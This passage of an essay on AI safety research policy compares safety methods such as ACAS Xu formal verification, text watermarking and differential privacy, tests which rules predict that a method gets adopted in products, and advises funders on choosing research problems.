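Formal verification is better suited to aviation's ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, from the verification competition, than to language models. The system's 45 networks have a fixed task and five fixed inputs, so engineers can state the rules as ranges of numbers. Under one rule, no network may advise "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no turn is needed, when another aircraft is approaching from between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.

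The software company MathWorks guides its customers through the proofs in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Its tool proved one rule for 42 of the networks and found violations in the other three. Another rule forbids "clear of conflict" from being the least likely advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved that rule for four networks, found violations in 39 and ran out of time on two. An engineer can use either kind of result, because a violation comes with an input on which the network breaks the rule.

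The example comes from a vendor. It shows that a company thinks the method has customers, but not that a regulator has approved an aircraft based on such a proof. Kaulen and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying systems in safety-critical fields, but they consider network verification an open problem. When a regulator asks for evidence on a fixed list of situations, developers have a reason to pay for proofs, and the list serves as the specification.

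The aviation case supports the rules about computation, usefulness and existing problems. Verifying such a small network takes a manageable amount of computation, leaves its behaviour unchanged and meets a need that engineers already have. The rule about scale matters little here because the networks can stay small.

### Which rules hold up

The comparison cases favour a weaker version of the rule about specifications, in which a method that needs a formal specification can still find users if somebody can write one. Watermarks are specified in terms of word statistics, differential privacy in terms of the influence of one example, and the aviation rules in terms of a handful of measurements, so none of them depends on a definition of harm.

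The rule about scale has the least support. Preference-based training and watermarking both reached products even though they become harder to apply to more capable models. A developer may adopt a method because it works on its current model and deal with later models when they arrive.

The rules about usefulness and existing problems fit the cases best, as long as legal duties count as problems. Cost matters relative to benefit, so developers pay for human ratings but not for full Bayesian sampling. VaultGemma gives some support to the suggested sixth rule, that no simpler method does nearly the same job, because ordinary changes to training also reduced memorisation.

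The eight cases are weak evidence for these rules. Five yes-or-no rules allow 32 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of them, so other sets of rules would fit equally well. The outcomes were also known before anyone chose the cases, so it is easy to judge in hindsight that a successful method was useful or took few resources. Certified robustness breaks several rules, so we can't tell from its low adoption which of them mattered. Companies may also be using some of the methods without disclosing it.

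Another weakness of the three language-model comparisons is that the developers' own researchers did much of the work. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of what gets a method into a product than of what gets it from a university to a company. A fairer test would take a random sample of safety papers from a single year and have people who don't know the outcomes rate each method before researchers look up which methods developers had used.

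### What the unadopted methods left behind

A method that never reaches products can still have been worth studying, partly because of what the people who studied it go on to do. Sven Gowal, Robert Stanforth, Rudy Bunel and Pushmeet Kohli worked at DeepMind in 2018 on training image classifiers with certified robustness. All four co-wrote the SynthID-Text paper, which also contains precise definitions and proofs. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to found adversarial training, co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced VaultGemma's training method. This does not prove that the earlier work was necessary, since able researchers might have done well without it.

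Attack tests have spread more widely than the defences they were meant to test. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that attackers could extract training text from a language model. Google now uses tests of this kind to compare its Gemma models, including those trained without a privacy guarantee. The tests work on any finished model and take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train with a privacy guarantee.

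The academic work also taught researchers to distrust their own good results. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described an image defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier was 92 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures, and in his demonstration the paper's own attack raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. An attack that raises accuracy must contain a mistake. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

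Carlini also gave a reason to test against attackers even when the worry is accidental failure. If someone trying to cause a failure can't, it is unlikely to happen by chance, provided the attacker is competent.

### How academic effort has shifted

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

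Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The count for the whole period includes 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards. Researchers seem to have added other problems rather than abandoned this one, since attacks and defences still make up about a third of the total.

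The classification makes it hard to track the four methods. Neither formal verification nor uncertainty estimation is one of the 17 topics, and a separate class for reliability and truthfulness probably includes many papers on them. Only nine papers from 2019 are classified as safety, although hundreds of researchers were already working on adversarial examples, so most of that work must be in another class. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

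The most useful finding for a funder may be that most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers with no verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link. A funder may therefore achieve more by influencing which problems these researchers choose than by paying for more papers.

### Which problems to choose

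Carlini advised safety researchers to avoid any problem whose solution would also have to solve adversarial examples. Researchers have made so little progress on the small image version that they are unlikely to do better on a harder problem that contains it. A funder who agrees would check whether each proposal needs a model that nobody can fool, and would instead fund work that assumes the model will sometimes fail, such as permission systems and monitoring.

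His advice conflicts with the rule about existing problems, because jailbreaks are a problem developers already have and they involve adversarial examples. Developers cannot avoid jailbreaks by choosing another topic, but they can aim lower and try to make attacks slower or easier to notice. Watermarking avoids the difficulty in a similar way, since the detector is useful on unedited text even if a determined person can defeat it.

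Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, recommend working on small, well-defined problems, because a field that can't make progress on these has little hope of progress on larger, vaguer ones. The two pieces of advice are compatible if researchers study a small adversarial problem to learn from it, without promising a secure product. Rando and colleagues think demonstrating an attack on a real system can still be worthwhile, even when nobody can define the harm exactly.

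The perturbation ball is the obvious objection to studying small, well-defined problems. Researchers worked on it for a decade, and most of that work did not carry over to larger changes to the input. A funder who follows Rando and colleagues could reduce this risk by paying for an early transfer test. The test could check whether a defence against jailbreaks with a ten-token prefix also works against longer prefixes or rewording, so that a failure shows up after one year rather than ten.

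Other researchers work directly on what developers need now. The work on SynthID-Text, for example, included unglamorous tasks such as making a watermark compatible with speculative sampling. Academics who want their methods deployed need to know a developer's limits on delay, cost and wrongly refused requests, and often need access to its systems. A funder can help by arranging that access. But developers already have a commercial reason to do this work, so the funder may be paying for something that would have happened anyway.

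Developers increasingly protect their models with several layers of safeguards and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they also worry that it prevents outsiders from testing the defences properly. Newer models may be harder to attack on average and still fail against the best attacks. Funding independent testers with deep access to a system would address the testing problem more directly than adding another defence.

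Long-term research on proofs and certificates could become useful in two ways. First, AI systems may make proofs easy to write and check. The remaining work would then be to state the right properties, so a funder could pay now for specifications of software, permissions and physical controls, though these would not by themselves define harmful text. Second, regulators may demand guarantees. Article 50 requires much less than a proof, but it shows how quickly a legal duty can lead a developer to put a method it had set aside into its products.

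Google had used a text watermark in Gemini for about two years when that duty took effect, so legislators were requiring something that already worked to a degree. Nobody can yet offer a comparable guarantee about what a chatbot will say. A funder who expects such a requirement would do best to start with narrow systems that have fixed inputs and written rules, as in aviation, and to treat a guarantee for open conversation as a separate and much riskier project.
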